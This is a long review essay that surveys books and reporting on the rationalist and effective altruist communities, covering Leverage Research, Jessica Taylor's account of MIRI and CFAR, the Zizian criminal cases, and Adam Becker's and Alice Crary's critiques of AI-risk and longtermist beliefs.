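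This complicates Brennan's report that Leverage had no single wrongdoer. People may well have hurt one another without orders, but when a senior researcher tried to stop it, the founder, who had a promise to keep, stood in her way. Leverage's leaders also controlled the buildings where many staff lived, and some foreign employees' visas depended on their jobs. Anders had romantic relationships with people who worked for him. He told Laurenson that keeping one of these relationships secret was "the worst thing I've done", but added that "it depends how you measure".

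Meanwhile, researchers kept encountering mental images that seemed to have a will of their own. They called these "intention objects", though some said "demons", and by late 2018 some believed that the objects spread from person to person. Former members call the following months the Intention War. Colleagues told Tee Barnett that he was passing on objects like a germ and asked him to stay away from a good friend. He refused and left his subgroup. Freeman proposed testing people who thought they could read others at a distance by asking them to say whether anyone was behind a wall. Nothing his colleagues showed him was convincing. Anders effectively dissolved the organisation on 30 June 2019.

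The after-effects vary widely, as Van Nostrand would expect. Dama has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive. Crotteau, now married to him, doesn't feel fully recovered either. Freeman runs Reserve and still thinks his colleagues were pursuing something real.

Laurenson does not say whether Leverage was a cult. She writes that most of the drama could have ordinary causes in how people lived and worked there. She also thinks it plausible that patterns left by trauma can sustain themselves, and that treating them as beings may sometimes help people heal, whether or not demons exist. She is sceptical of parts of the 2021 essay in which Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, first described the fear of "mental invasion" at length. Some of Curzi's colleagues disputed the essay's details, and Laurenson found "little evidence of psychotic breaks".

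### Laurenson's position and her critics

Laurenson had very close access to the people she wrote about. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* (2026), she explains that she befriended many former members from 2020, when her own spiritual practice began to produce experiences like theirs. She is a close friend of Dama and gave a toast at his wedding. She recorded sixteen interviews with Anders, but let nobody in the story read it before publication. New York Magazine had commissioned the piece and would have paid her $9,500, but she withdrew it after a dozen drafts because she felt any version printed there would be subtly hostile to Leverage and to a spiritual outlook she shares. She then hired fact-checkers with the help of a $35,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

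Tallinn finances that fund and had also funded Leverage. David Z. Morris, who has written a book about Bankman-Fried, calls Laurenson's report "paid propaganda" in *Crying Through the Walls* (2026). Laurenson answers that Tallinn doesn't run the grant programme and, as far as she knows, has never dealt with her. By her account, the story was also nearly publishable before she asked for the money, which supports her side. Her friendships are a more serious conflict of interest, and they began years before the grant.

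Morris has a better point when he complains that Laurenson tells a simple chronological story and hardly examines Anders's hold over his followers. Curzi recalled a supervisor confiding that Anders might be the best philosopher who had ever lived, which is close to what sociologists mean by charismatic authority. Morris also argues that billionaires funded Leverage to keep clever young people from questioning wealth and power, but he gives evidence only of the funding, not of that motive. He insults Laurenson at length, partly over her brief engagement to Curtis Yarvin, a far-right writer, yet he takes most of his case against Leverage from her reporting, including the screams, the injuries and the hiring of several neoreactionaries. Today in Tabs' *Over Leveraged* (2026) is similarly scornful and calls her a friend and fan of Anders.

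Habryka of Lightcone, once an intern at Leverage, is harder to dismiss. In comments quoted in the forum post *Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, he accepts almost everything in Laurenson's report as literally true but thinks it emphasises the wrong things. He says it omits Leverage's spies in other organisations, its attempt to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism (a leading EA organisation), and many plain lies by its staff. He also says several people clearly did have psychotic breaks. Habryka isn't neutral, since he worked at the Centre, but if Leverage did spy on other organisations, that would considerably change Laurenson's account, which mostly describes people who hurt themselves and one another while trying to improve their minds.

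Leverage's own defence came before her report. In 2022 Anders published an internal inquiry that attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulties of an intense, unusual project and of psychological self-improvement. Dama and Crotteau, who had taken part hoping for some accountability, felt that it "whitewashed" what had happened. Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, wrote a warmer defence in December 2021, which *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (2022) quotes. She argued that what looked from outside like "unproductive delusion" was deliberate, managed exploration of theories, and many in the group came away believing they had made groundbreaking discoveries. She also acknowledged how badly the break-up hurt people who had relied on the organisation. The researchers' belief is weak evidence for the discoveries, however, given that a test as simple as Freeman's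 had failed to convince one of their own colleagues.

### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

The writer Aella replied to Curzi's essay that established rationalist communities have excellent norms against the kind of thing Curzi described, and that trouble typically comes from a strong leader with an isolated subgroup and new norms. Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought this was false. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she argues that most of what people condemned at Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR, two of the community's central institutions.

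Taylor describes a change in 2017, when MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Research became secret, and managers told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from writing a blog post that estimated when such AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might bring it sooner. "Debugging", or fixing one another's mental problems, was hierarchical, as it had been at Leverage, and Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, did a lot of it. Taylor once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. Salamon later replied that some people did have that plan, but that the community usually accepted people who didn't change themselves.

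In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs. She believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She asks whether this was surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think a blog post could destroy the world. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had gone into psychiatric institutions, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She still doesn't think "cult" is the right charge, since ordinary companies also damage people, and she doesn't regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

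Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that Taylor had blamed the wrong people. He wrote that most or all of the people who became psychotic had links to the Zizians or to a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI long before and now thought it corrupt. According to Alexander, that circle tried to "jailbreak" people from conventional society through gruelling conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelics. He also thought MIRI had been right to treat talk of demons as a medical matter, while Taylor preferred Leverage's willingness to discuss it. Alexander said he lacked hard evidence for all of this, and he revised his account after talking to Vassar, who disagreed. The two men agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses in one part of the community around 2017, and that Vassar may not have been a central member of that part. In the same thread, someone who had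 been through a psychosis blamed casual drug use and said Vassar had chided them for it.

If Alexander is right, we can learn little about MIRI as an employer from the hospital cases. But his objection doesn't apply to the secrecy or the debugging, which Taylor saw at the centre of the community rather than in a splinter group. Her memoir is good evidence against Aella on those points, but weaker evidence that MIRI was as bad as Leverage. Taylor herself says MIRI put less time pressure on its staff, and another reader pointed to the 75-hour weeks at Leverage, which left people little time to realise that the place was bad for them.

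Taylor replied that Alexander had contradicted himself. He found it absurd that people at Leverage feared catching harmful mental objects from one another, yet he suggested that Vassar could help drive people mad by talking to them. Taylor argued that if such influence is weak, the accusation against Vassar has no merit, and if it is strong, Leverage had been studying something real. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward" and admitted some inconsistency. He said he hated having to admit that cults are possible, because evangelicals could then use the same reasoning to kidnap and "deprogram" one of their own who had become an atheist.

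## Books and reports on the Zizians

Outsiders know the Zizians mainly through their leader's blog, court files and news reports. The group is a small circle of young people, many of them computer scientists, around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who goes by Ziz. Outsiders gave the group its name. LaSota's lawyers told a federal court that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to Courthouse News' *Lawyers for Jack 'Ziz' LaSota seek competency review* (2026). WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) counted seven members in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. They are presumed innocent, and much of the reporting on who killed whom is still allegation.

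### The break with the community

LaSota grew up in Alaska, studied computer engineering and moved to the Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI disaster. Evan Ratliff, who followed the story for Wired for about two years, reports that she went to CFAR events and made friends who shared her veganism and her fear of AI. Some of them lived together on boats to avoid Bay Area rents. On her blog, she argued that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and even different genders. She also decided that MIRI and CFAR had betrayed their principles.

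In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others who were protesting in robes and masks at a site in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding a reunion. Authorities allege that she later faked her death to escape the charges. By 2022, several people in her circle were living in trucks and trailers on land in Vallejo owned by Curtis Lind, who was trying to evict them over unpaid rent.

### Six deaths or eight

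Prosecutors say that three tenants, Suri Dao, Alexander Leatham and Emma Borhanian, attacked Lind that November. Lind lost an eye and was stabbed through the torso with a sword, but he survived and shot Borhanian dead. The Washington Examiner's *'Zizian' suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) describes his shot as self-defence. Leatham has shouted in court that Lind murdered Borhanian.

On New Year's Eve, Richard and Rita Zajko were shot at their home in Pennsylvania. Their only child, Michelle Zajko, belonged to LaSota's circle. In January 2025, Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify against Dao and Leatham. Within days, David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Felix "Ophelia" Bauckholt, another member of LaSota's circle, died in a shootout on a Vermont highway.

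VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, links the Zizians to "a string of six homicides." Members allegedly killed only four of the six people, since Lind shot Borhanian and a Border Patrol agent shot Bauckholt. The publisher of Andy Ngo's *The Zizians* (2026) counts eight "violent deaths." In his news reporting, Ngo reaches that total by adding two suicides to the six homicides, and dates the deaths from 2018 to 2025.

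### The charges and the evidence

As of March 2026, LaSota was not charged with causing any of the deaths. Police had arrested her, Zajko and Daniel Blank in western Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. The state charged all three with trespassing and with illegally possessing guns and drugs, including LSD. VTDigger (2025) counted 44 charges between them in July 2025, with possible sentences of up to 20 years. LaSota is also charged in Pennsylvania with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths, and in federal court with possessing guns while a fugitive. Prosecutors say she had a .50-calibre rifle, a handgun and about 420 rounds of rifle ammunition.

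The federal case has moved slowly. The Banner reported that LaSota gave her name as "Justice" and her age as "Timeless" at her first appearance. In March 2026 the judge rejected her argument that the gun law violates the Second Amendment, and her lawyers said she was not mentally competent to stand trial. The judge later granted their request for an evaluation. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported on 12 November that she will act as her own lawyer, which a court can allow only if the defendant is competent.

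On 24 June 2026 Tanner Rouse, the district attorney of Delaware County, charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. Court filings describe a neighbour's doorbell recording of a car arriving at about 11:29 p.m. and a voice shouting "what sounds like" the word "Mom". Police found two 9mm shell casings near the bodies, and also Michelle Zajko's driving licence. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) adds that investigators connected the casings to others from the backyard of her Vermont house. Rouse also said that investigators had found a list on her phone of things that had gone wrong in the killing.

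Rouse admitted that he has no "smoking gun". Investigators have not found the weapon, and he doesn't know who fired it or who else took part. News reports also differ on parts of his case. ABC News reported him saying that Zajko and an accomplice arranged for someone to send texts from the phones they had left in Vermont. According to Law & Crime's *Mother trying to 'bury the hatchet' with her daughter killed*, her list of mistakes included failing to arrange this.

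Zajko denies the killings and has suggested that her father may have shot her mother and then himself. Police found no gun in the house, so if that is what happened, someone else must have removed it.

The evidence about the Vermont shootout is also in dispute. Federal investigators say that Teresa Youngblut, who was driving, got out of the car, drew a pistol and fired at Maland without warning. They recovered two casings that match the calibre of her gun. In Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026), her lawyer says that agents forced the pair out of the car after a 36-minute stop, and that "at least one Border Patrol Agent" fired. He does not say who shot first. An agent reported that Bauckholt was trying to draw a weapon, and investigators found a pistol still in Bauckholt's holster. Officers had watched the two for about a week,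 so the defence wants a court order to preserve any useful evidence on the officers' phones. Zajko goes much further than the lawyer, claiming that the authorities murdered Bauckholt and framed Youngblut, and that police arrested her own group in Maryland to stop them from proving it.

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Jack LaSota | Guns, drugs and trespassing in Maryland; federal gun charge; obstruction in Pennsylvania | Will represent herself in the federal case, November 2026 (Fenton) |
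| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; guns, drugs and trespassing in Maryland; federal charge of lying to buy guns | Move to Pennsylvania unsettled, June 2026 (Law & Crime) |
| Daniel Blank | Guns, drugs and trespassing in Maryland | State case pending, June 2026 (VTDigger) |
| Teresa Youngblut | Federal murder charge, with a possible death sentence; assault and gun charges | Pleaded not guilty; no deadline for pre-trial motions, July 2026 (Vermont Business Magazine) |
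| Suri Dao | Murder of Borhanian and attempted murder of Lind | Competency hearing set for March 2026 (Washington Examiner) |
| Alexander Leatham | Murder of Borhanian and attempted murder of Lind | Trial set for August 2026 (Washington Examiner) |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Awaiting trial, February 2026 (WHYY) |

According to the Examiner, California can hold people responsible for a death that occurs while they commit a serious crime. Dao and Leatham therefore face a murder charge over a shot that Lind fired, and a conviction would not mean that either of them had killed anyone.

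### Ratliff and Beam

Ratliff says that the story changes with the question asked. This fits the court cases, because each death has a different and fairly ordinary possible trigger. Lind was evicting his tenants when they allegedly attacked him, and he was a key witness when someone killed him. Zajko had fallen out with her parents, but her mother had texted her an apology that New Year's Eve, and Rouse still finds the motive "difficult" to state. Maland died in a traffic stop, and nobody has explained publicly what Youngblut was doing in Vermont. But the question of how these people met soon leads to CFAR and LessWrong. Ratliff is the most faithful to the evidence, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each answer.

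Christopher Beam, who reported on the group for The New York Times in July 2025, puts more emphasis on the AI safety world. California Sun's *Christopher Beam on how AI safety birthed a killing spree* (2025) summarises his story as being about gifted people, some from Google and NASA, who turned fear of AI and rationalist thinking into "deadly extremism". It contrasts them with the dropouts who followed Charles Manson, and adds that California's tolerance for radical ideas made their extremism possible.

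There is good evidence for the first part of this explanation. LaSota moved to California because of AI, wrote about it at length and protested against the organisations she thought had failed. Fear of AI evidently brought her into the community and gave her a reason to quarrel with it. That fear explains the violence much less well. Members allegedly killed a landlord, an older couple and a border agent. None of them was building AI, and nobody has shown from the charges that the killers thought these deaths would make AI safer.

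A rationalist idea could still have affected how members behaved in a quarrel over something else. The rule of escalation that Brennan blames, for example, would apply to a landlord with an eviction order. But members' writings can only show what they believed. To connect the rule to the attack on Lind, a prosecutor or reporter would need evidence closer to the event, such as a message from one of the attackers.

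### Andy Ngo's book

Ngo, a journalist known for his hostile reporting on the far left, published the first long account of the Zizians to centre on transgender identity and left-wing extremism. His publisher, Center Street, revised its description before the book came out on 13 October 2026. In an earlier listing, the book was titled *The Cult of Ziz* (2026) and subtitled "The Rise of Trans Extremism in America", and the publisher called the Zizians a "transgender leftist anarchist terror group". The publisher later changed the subtitle to "Inside a Trans Death Cult" and called them a "transgender leftist 'rationalist' group". This added rationalism to the publisher's original explanation of the group and kept the word "trans" on the cover.

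The publisher also changed its claim about access. It first promised "exclusive access to court records, witnesses, and family members", although court records are mostly open to anyone. It now claims exclusive access only to "firsthand witnesses and family members", and says that Ngo also drew on court records. If the relatives did talk to him, he has an advantage over the Associated Press, whose reporters asked relatives of both the victims and the accused for comment without success. The publisher's claim that other media were reluctant to investigate is wrong. Wired had followed the group for about two years, and the Associated Press published a long article on the six deaths the day before the Maryland arrests.

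Ngo has some evidence for his theme. Several of the defendants are transgender, and some link their prosecution to that. Leatham called the California case "a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people", and LaSota's own lawyer said that she equated being a fugitive with being transgender. Ngo also reports that the group wrote about experimenting on its members and about the special mental gifts of transgender people. This evidence concerns what members believed and how they understand their arrests, but it doesn't explain why anyone would shoot the Zajkos. To establish a rise of "trans extremism in America", Ngo would also need more cases than one small group whose members had much else in common, including their diet and reading.

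Jonathan Kay's *Zizians* (2026), a favourable review in the magazine Quillette, draws a rather different lesson from the book. Its headline calls LaSota a "transgender Sith Lord", after the villains of *Star Wars*, but its summary credits Ngo with showing how LaSota made a cult out of "AI doom and Roko's Basilisk". The basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. The summary is closer to Beam's explanation than to Ngo's subtitle. Kay also reviews a history of a Prussian sect whose founder taught that the universe came from a fiery primal being and a watery one. If he is right that the two groups resemble each other, neither gender politics nor computers can be essential to the pattern.

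### The leader and the word "cult"

Ngo's publisher compares LaSota to Manson and says she had a "fatal grip" on her followers. In the earlier description, the publisher stated as fact that she "manipulates followers into carrying out horrific acts of violence", though prosecutors had not charged her with that. Anna Salamon's account of how LaSota treated followers is that of an opponent in a bitter quarrel, and Snyder apparently had little direct contact with LaSota. The FBI is investigating the Zizians as an organised crime cell, according to the Examiner, and might yet find evidence that LaSota gave orders.

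Zajko objected to the comparison well before the book appeared. In an open letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), she complained that journalists had made her friends into "the Manson family" and wrote that they "aren't a murder cult". She is not a neutral source, but she has a point about how the label spread. Brandon Jeffries, the Maryland trooper who made the arrests, had heard about the Associated Press article from a dispatcher, and he told the landowner to look up "Zizians" on Google. He then wrote in his report that the suspects had "ties with the Zizians Cult". Federal prosecutors later cited media reports about the group to justify searching the trucks. Writers who cite the police report as official evidence of a cult are therefore partly repeating press coverage.

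Blank's lawyer is trying to separate him from the label altogether. His parents want him released on bail, and the lawyer argues that he "should not be detained because of the company in which he was arrested."

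## Adam Becker's case against the movement's beliefs

Many people share the fear of AI that drew LaSota to California, and nearly all of them live peacefully. Adam Becker thinks they are wrong about AI, and so are the billionaires who expect it to save everyone. His *More Everything Forever* (Basic Books, 2025) is the fullest critical book about these circles by a journalist. Becker earned a doctorate in cosmology in 2012 and then became a science writer. He opens the book with his interview of Yudkowsky, who had refused to be interviewed by Chivers, a far friendlier writer.

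In the Truthdig interview *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Becker recalls meeting many of the movement's ideas in science fiction as a teenager and hearing of the futurist Ray Kurzweil in college. He thought the ideas were bad but that few people took them seriously. When he moved to the Bay Area, about 13 years before the interview, he was amazed to find them everywhere, with billionaires funding the people who promoted them.

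### The promise

*The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes the book on Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, which include perfect health, immortality and, at the very least, "mansions with robotic servants for everyone". Kurzweil expects a "Singularity" in about 2045, when machines will have improved themselves so far that people can upload their minds into computers and live for ever. Elon Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050. Longtermists such as the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill give great weight to the quadrillions of people who might one day live among the stars.

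Becker calls all of this "the ideology of technological salvation". He summarizes the plan as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL covers nearly the same set of beliefs. Grouping these beliefs lets Becker treat a rationalist in a Berkeley group house and the owner of a rocket company as followers of one doctrine, but a good argument against one of these people may not apply to the other.

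### Mars and the limits of growth

One example is Musk's plan for a Mars colony that would survive even if an asteroid or a nuclear war stopped the rockets from Earth. Becker points out that Earth was still a nicer place than Mars after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, he calls a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars "effectively impossible", because the planet has too much radiation, too little gravity, no air and dirt "made of poison". The poison is perchlorates, chemicals that would contaminate crops. Biblioracle's *We're Not Going to Colonize Mars* repeats the book's point that pregnant women might have to live in a centrifuge, because gravity is about a third of Earth's. Becker also notes that no spacecraft has ever carried more than eight people. Even if one could carry a hundred, Musk would need 10,000 flights of six to nine months each.

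Becker told Truthdig that people can't live on Mars in the foreseeable future and might never do so, though he doesn't rule it out for ever. Dave Karpf, a political scientist and friend of Becker's, ranks this chapter in his review with the best writing on the subject. But settling Mars is Musk's project, and a rationalist who fears AI could accept the whole chapter and still be just as afraid.

In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), Becker objects to endless growth because of the energy it would require. If energy use keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, which he believes is roughly its pace over the last few centuries, people would need all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years. He says they would need the sun's whole output a thousand years later, and that of the observable universe a few thousand years after that.

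The arithmetic is roughly right. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use doubles about every 23 years. People now use around 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives nearly 9,000 times as much in sunlight. Energy use would reach about that level after 13 doublings, or about 300 years. The sun's total output is some two billion times greater still, and energy use would match it after another 31 doublings, or a little over 700 more years. Some centuries later, even ships travelling at the speed of light couldn't reach new stars fast enough to sustain the growth.

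So growth at this rate has to end, and quite soon on the timescales of people who worry about the death of the universe. This is a good objection to the "forever" in Becker's title, but a much weaker one to what most rationalists believe. A civilisation could stop growing once it used one star's energy and still be enormous, and an AI could kill everyone using far less energy than that.

### Huge numbers and tiny chances

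Becker's argument against longtermism is closer to the community's own thinking. Longtermists sometimes estimate that 10⁵² people could live in the future, then multiply that number by the chance that some action today will make such a future possible. If a donation has one chance in 10⁴⁰ of doing so, it saves a trillion lives on average, which is a thousand times better than rescuing a billion living people for certain. But if the chance is a million times smaller, the donation saves only a million lives on average, and rescuing the billion is much better. Nobody can measure chances this small, and Becker writes that the longtermists' arguments "fall apart if those probabilities are wrong".

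He adds a second difficulty from the philosopher David Thorstad. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries, and almost none of those 10⁵² people would ever live. The longtermist argument therefore works only if the risk falls almost to zero and stays there for billions of years. Some longtermists hope that a well-designed AI would detect and prevent every later threat. Becker considers this step in their reasoning, which fits his phrase "technological salvation," wildly speculative.

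Chivers's fear for his children doesn't depend on any of this. A 1 or 2 per cent chance within their lifetime was enough to frighten him, and he based that figure on surveys of AI researchers. Becker responds to such surveys separately by citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains that they leave "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI able to do whatever people can) undefined and sample unrepresentative groups. These are good reasons to distrust an exact percentage, but they don't show that the true figure is close to zero.

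### One belief behind the hope and the fear

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested dealing with climate change by asking a superintelligent AI how to make clean energy cheaply, how to capture carbon and how to build a factory that does this for the whole planet. Becker compares this to asking a genie for three wishes. Yudkowsky fears that such an AI will kill everyone. Becker thinks both men believe in the same genie, a machine so clever that it will settle humanity's fate. He calls inevitable utopia and inevitable apocalypse "just stories that we tell".

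Becker rejects the shared belief on several grounds. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. Kurzweil's main evidence was the steady shrinking of computer chips, but that depended on companies spending more and more money, and it must stop before a transistor is smaller than an atom. Kurzweil also lists historical milestones that seem to come ever faster, but people remember the recent past in more detail, so almost any such list would show the same pattern. On climate change, Becker thinks we already have most of the technology we need but lack political agreement.

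Hope and fear about AI do have a common root, which helps explain why people who were afraid of AI set up companies to build it. But that isn't evidence against the fear. Someone who thinks a new drug is very strong will expect it both to cure people and to poison them, and the way to find out if they're right is to test the drug.

### The comparison with religion

Becker considers the science weak and tries to explain why clever people believe it. He told Hendrix that they have "almost a religious faith", which gives them moral absolution, a sense of meaning and the promise of escaping every limit, including death. He told Truthdig that it also provides "in some cases, a kind of community". He traces the ideas to early science fiction and to Christian movements that expected technology to help bring about the Second Coming. He also sees the fear of death as a personal motive, and describes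 how Kurzweil built a philosophy around defeating death after losing his father early.

In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, an interview with Riley, Becker said that Yudkowsky was acting in good faith and that Kurzweil was "deluded" but no charlatan. He was less sure that the billionaires were sincere. He also acknowledged that his knowledge of religion was limited. He grew up in a fairly secular Jewish family, so he asked Christian friends what certain words meant to them and relied on the writer Megan O'Gieblyn, who had the religious training he lacked.

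The idea of absolution fits the billionaires much better than the rationalists. A billionaire who thinks his company will save humanity can use that belief to excuse getting richer. Becker says that Yudkowsky's belief also comforts him, because he doesn't have to wonder whether he is working on the right thing. But in Brennan's account, the same belief was closer to a duty than an excuse, since it weighed on members who lacked the skills to help, and Mike Blume used it to get himself out of bed.

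A sense of meaning is also weak evidence that something is a religion. Becker told Riley that his own work keeps him from feeling "directionless" during what he sees as a political crisis in America, and nobody would call his journalism a religion for that reason. He also admitted that he was "playing psychoanalyst" to the community, a method Chivers had already warned against, and that it would probably get him into trouble.

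### What Becker read and whom he met

Becker worked mainly from texts. He said on StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker* that he had read "a lot of really bad writing" by technology executives and their defenders. He could judge some of their claims himself, but he read further and interviewed specialists on biology, the areas of physics he didn't know well, and other subjects. Then he asked the executives for interviews and warned them that the book would be critical, and almost all of them refused.

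The thinkers were more willing to talk than the businessmen. Besides Yudkowsky, Becker interviewed Ord and Anders Sandberg, the Future of Humanity Institute researcher who also appears in Ough's book. He did not interview MacAskill. He visited Trajan House in Oxford, where several EA organisations had their offices, and noted the vegan cafeteria, the gym and the expensive furniture. Sandberg wore a medallion for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. In the last chapter, Becker describes a dinner in Silicon Valley where everyone discusses how soon AGI will arrive, though none of them has a definition of it.

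These are good scenes, and they support what Becker wants to show about belief. An interview with Sandberg can show that he hopes to cheat death, but not what would happen to a junior colleague who called cryonics nonsense, or to a tenant who quarrelled with the rest of a group house. To learn that, Becker would have needed to interview the sort of people Brennan and Laurenson did. His years in the Bay Area taught him how widely people there accept the ideas, which is useful, but he could learn that without knowing how any household treats its members.

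### Admirers and opponents

Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the book "excellent and lively" and recommends it as a guide to AI as a myth rather than as a working technology. He compares the believers to the alchemists at the court of Rudolf II in Prague, who also promised eternal life and endless wealth and had a ruler's attention. He thinks Becker has much less to offer on Washington. From private conversations, Farrell concluded that senior Biden officials had expected something like the Singularity and restricted chip exports to China mainly for that reason. He reposted the review in October 2026 as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*.

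Farrell is kinder to the believers than Becker is. He writes that most are probably no more hypocritical than other people, and he wonders whether their faith made possible breakthroughs that would otherwise have looked too speculative to fund. He takes the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation helped start modern capitalism. Farrell leaves the question open, but if faith did have this effect, a belief can be religious in Becker's sense and still lead people to build something that works.

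A reviewer in Book Marks' *More Everything Forever* praised the book as a "much-needed reality check" but doubted that most technologists are as blinkered as Becker suggests. Even Socrates (2025), who hosts a podcast about the Singularity, found the book "sharp, timely, and necessary" in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths*.

David Wood, the futurist who had recommended Chivers's book, was furious about Becker's. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (Wood, 2025), he gives "three cheers" to Becker's portrait of the billionaires but accuses him of inventing weak versions of the case about AI. According to Wood, Becker assumes that engineers must understand and copy the human brain before they can build a superintelligence. Wood replies that engineers now train systems whose abilities nobody specified in advance. He also argues that the danger requires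 only that AI become good enough to help design better AI, not that progress follow a smooth exponential curve. Wood imagines a chimpanzee who reassures the others that humans have no single quality that makes them superior, so chimpanzees will stay in charge.

Wood is right about the curve. Becker's point about chips weakens Kurzweil's forecast of a date, but people can fear AI without having a date in mind, and AI has advanced a long way since Becker submitted his final edits just before the November 2024 election. Wood also asks why uncertainty about AI should be a reason to relax, when he and Becker both think uncertainty about the climate is a reason to cut emissions faster. Becker could reply that physicists understand warming far better than anyone understands a superintelligence. But that reply is about how likely the danger is, and showing that the people who fear AI are religious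 does not support it.

Effective altruists also had complaints. In *More Everything Forever*, an EA Forum post summarizing Becker's chapter on longtermism, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez accepts that criticism of longtermism is legitimate and shares Becker's dislike of arguments from tiny probabilities. But he objects that Becker says very little about the movement's work against malaria and poverty, or about the large shares of their incomes that Ord and MacAskill give away.

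The discussion underneath raises a more damaging point about Becker's claim that Ord and MacAskill are "out of step with the scientific mainstream" on extreme climate change. A commenter checked his notes and found a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book and an article by Torres, neither of which is a survey of climate scientists. Another commenter, who had talked to people at the UN's climate panel, partly agreed with Becker and thought that longtermists applied a double standard when they ranked AI so far above the climate. Nobody in the thread knew of a survey of climate experts about existential risk, so Becker may be right about their opinion, but he hasn't shown it.

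### From "religion" to "cult"

Becker's language has grown harsher since the book came out. By the time he talked to Riley, he had gone from "almost a religious faith" to "a new religion". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Becker reviewed it for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". He then discussed it on video with Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Karpf joked that rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood, and reports that Becker didn't find this funny because he thought it was "just plain true". Karpf himself concluded that rationalism isn't exactly a cult but is "not not a cult".

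In September 2026 Becker made the argument on a podcast episode titled "Stopping The AI Safety Cult". Hosts and editors often write such titles, so the wording may not be his. The title attacks a different group from the billionaires targeted in his book's subtitle, "AI Overlords, Space Empires, and Silicon Valley's Crusade". It accuses the people who warn about what those billionaires are building, including researchers who have never been to a rationalist meetup.

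The book gives some support to calling the movement a cult in the old sociological sense. Becker describes a new system of belief outside the established churches, with prophets, a promised paradise and an expected end of the world. He shows much less of the charismatic authority that the definition also requires, because he is more interested in whether Yudkowsky is right than in whether or why anyone obeys him.

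The book offers little support for calling the movement a cult in the sense that worries parents. Becker's closest thing to evidence of control is his remark on StarTalk that MIRI doesn't offer its employees a 401(k), the usual American retirement plan, because it thinks the end is near. If that's true, staff lose a valuable benefit because of the institute's belief. But they can still save for retirement on their own or take a job elsewhere.

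## Critics who see an ideology that serves the powerful

Becker mainly objects that the movement's beliefs are false. Other critics, mostly academics and political writers, care more about who benefits from them. They think the rationalists and effective altruists matter chiefly because they give wealthy technologists a noble reason to do what they wanted to do anyway. Some of these critics think rich people simply fund ideas that suit them, while others accuse the movement's leaders of hiding their aims from recruits. Émile Torres, the best known of these critics, now calls effective altruism a cult.

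### Ideas that donors like

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues, without accusing anyone of a plot, that longtermism attracts money because it doesn't challenge the economic system that made its donors rich. Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, but not the kind of social change that billionaires would dislike. Donors can therefore see themselves as humanity's rescuers without asking whether their own businesses are part of the problem.

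Crary traces this to the way longtermists compare outcomes, which is to add up wellbeing from no particular point of view. She thinks people who reason this way count deaths without being able to see the history of injustice that explains who dies, so they undervalue political movements that fight injustice. Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty inspired EA, also thinks longtermists worry too much about extinction. Crary replies that his own version of EA overlooks the same history.

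Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere. Her explanation doesn't require anyone to be cynical, because ideas will spread if rich people who find them agreeable pay to promote them. But she makes her theory hard to test. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that solving climate change requires "companies like Shell to go out of business". Crary dismisses this in an endnote as empty rhetoric, since he goes on to recommend donations. She may be right about him, but it is hard to think of anything he could have written that she would have counted against her theory.

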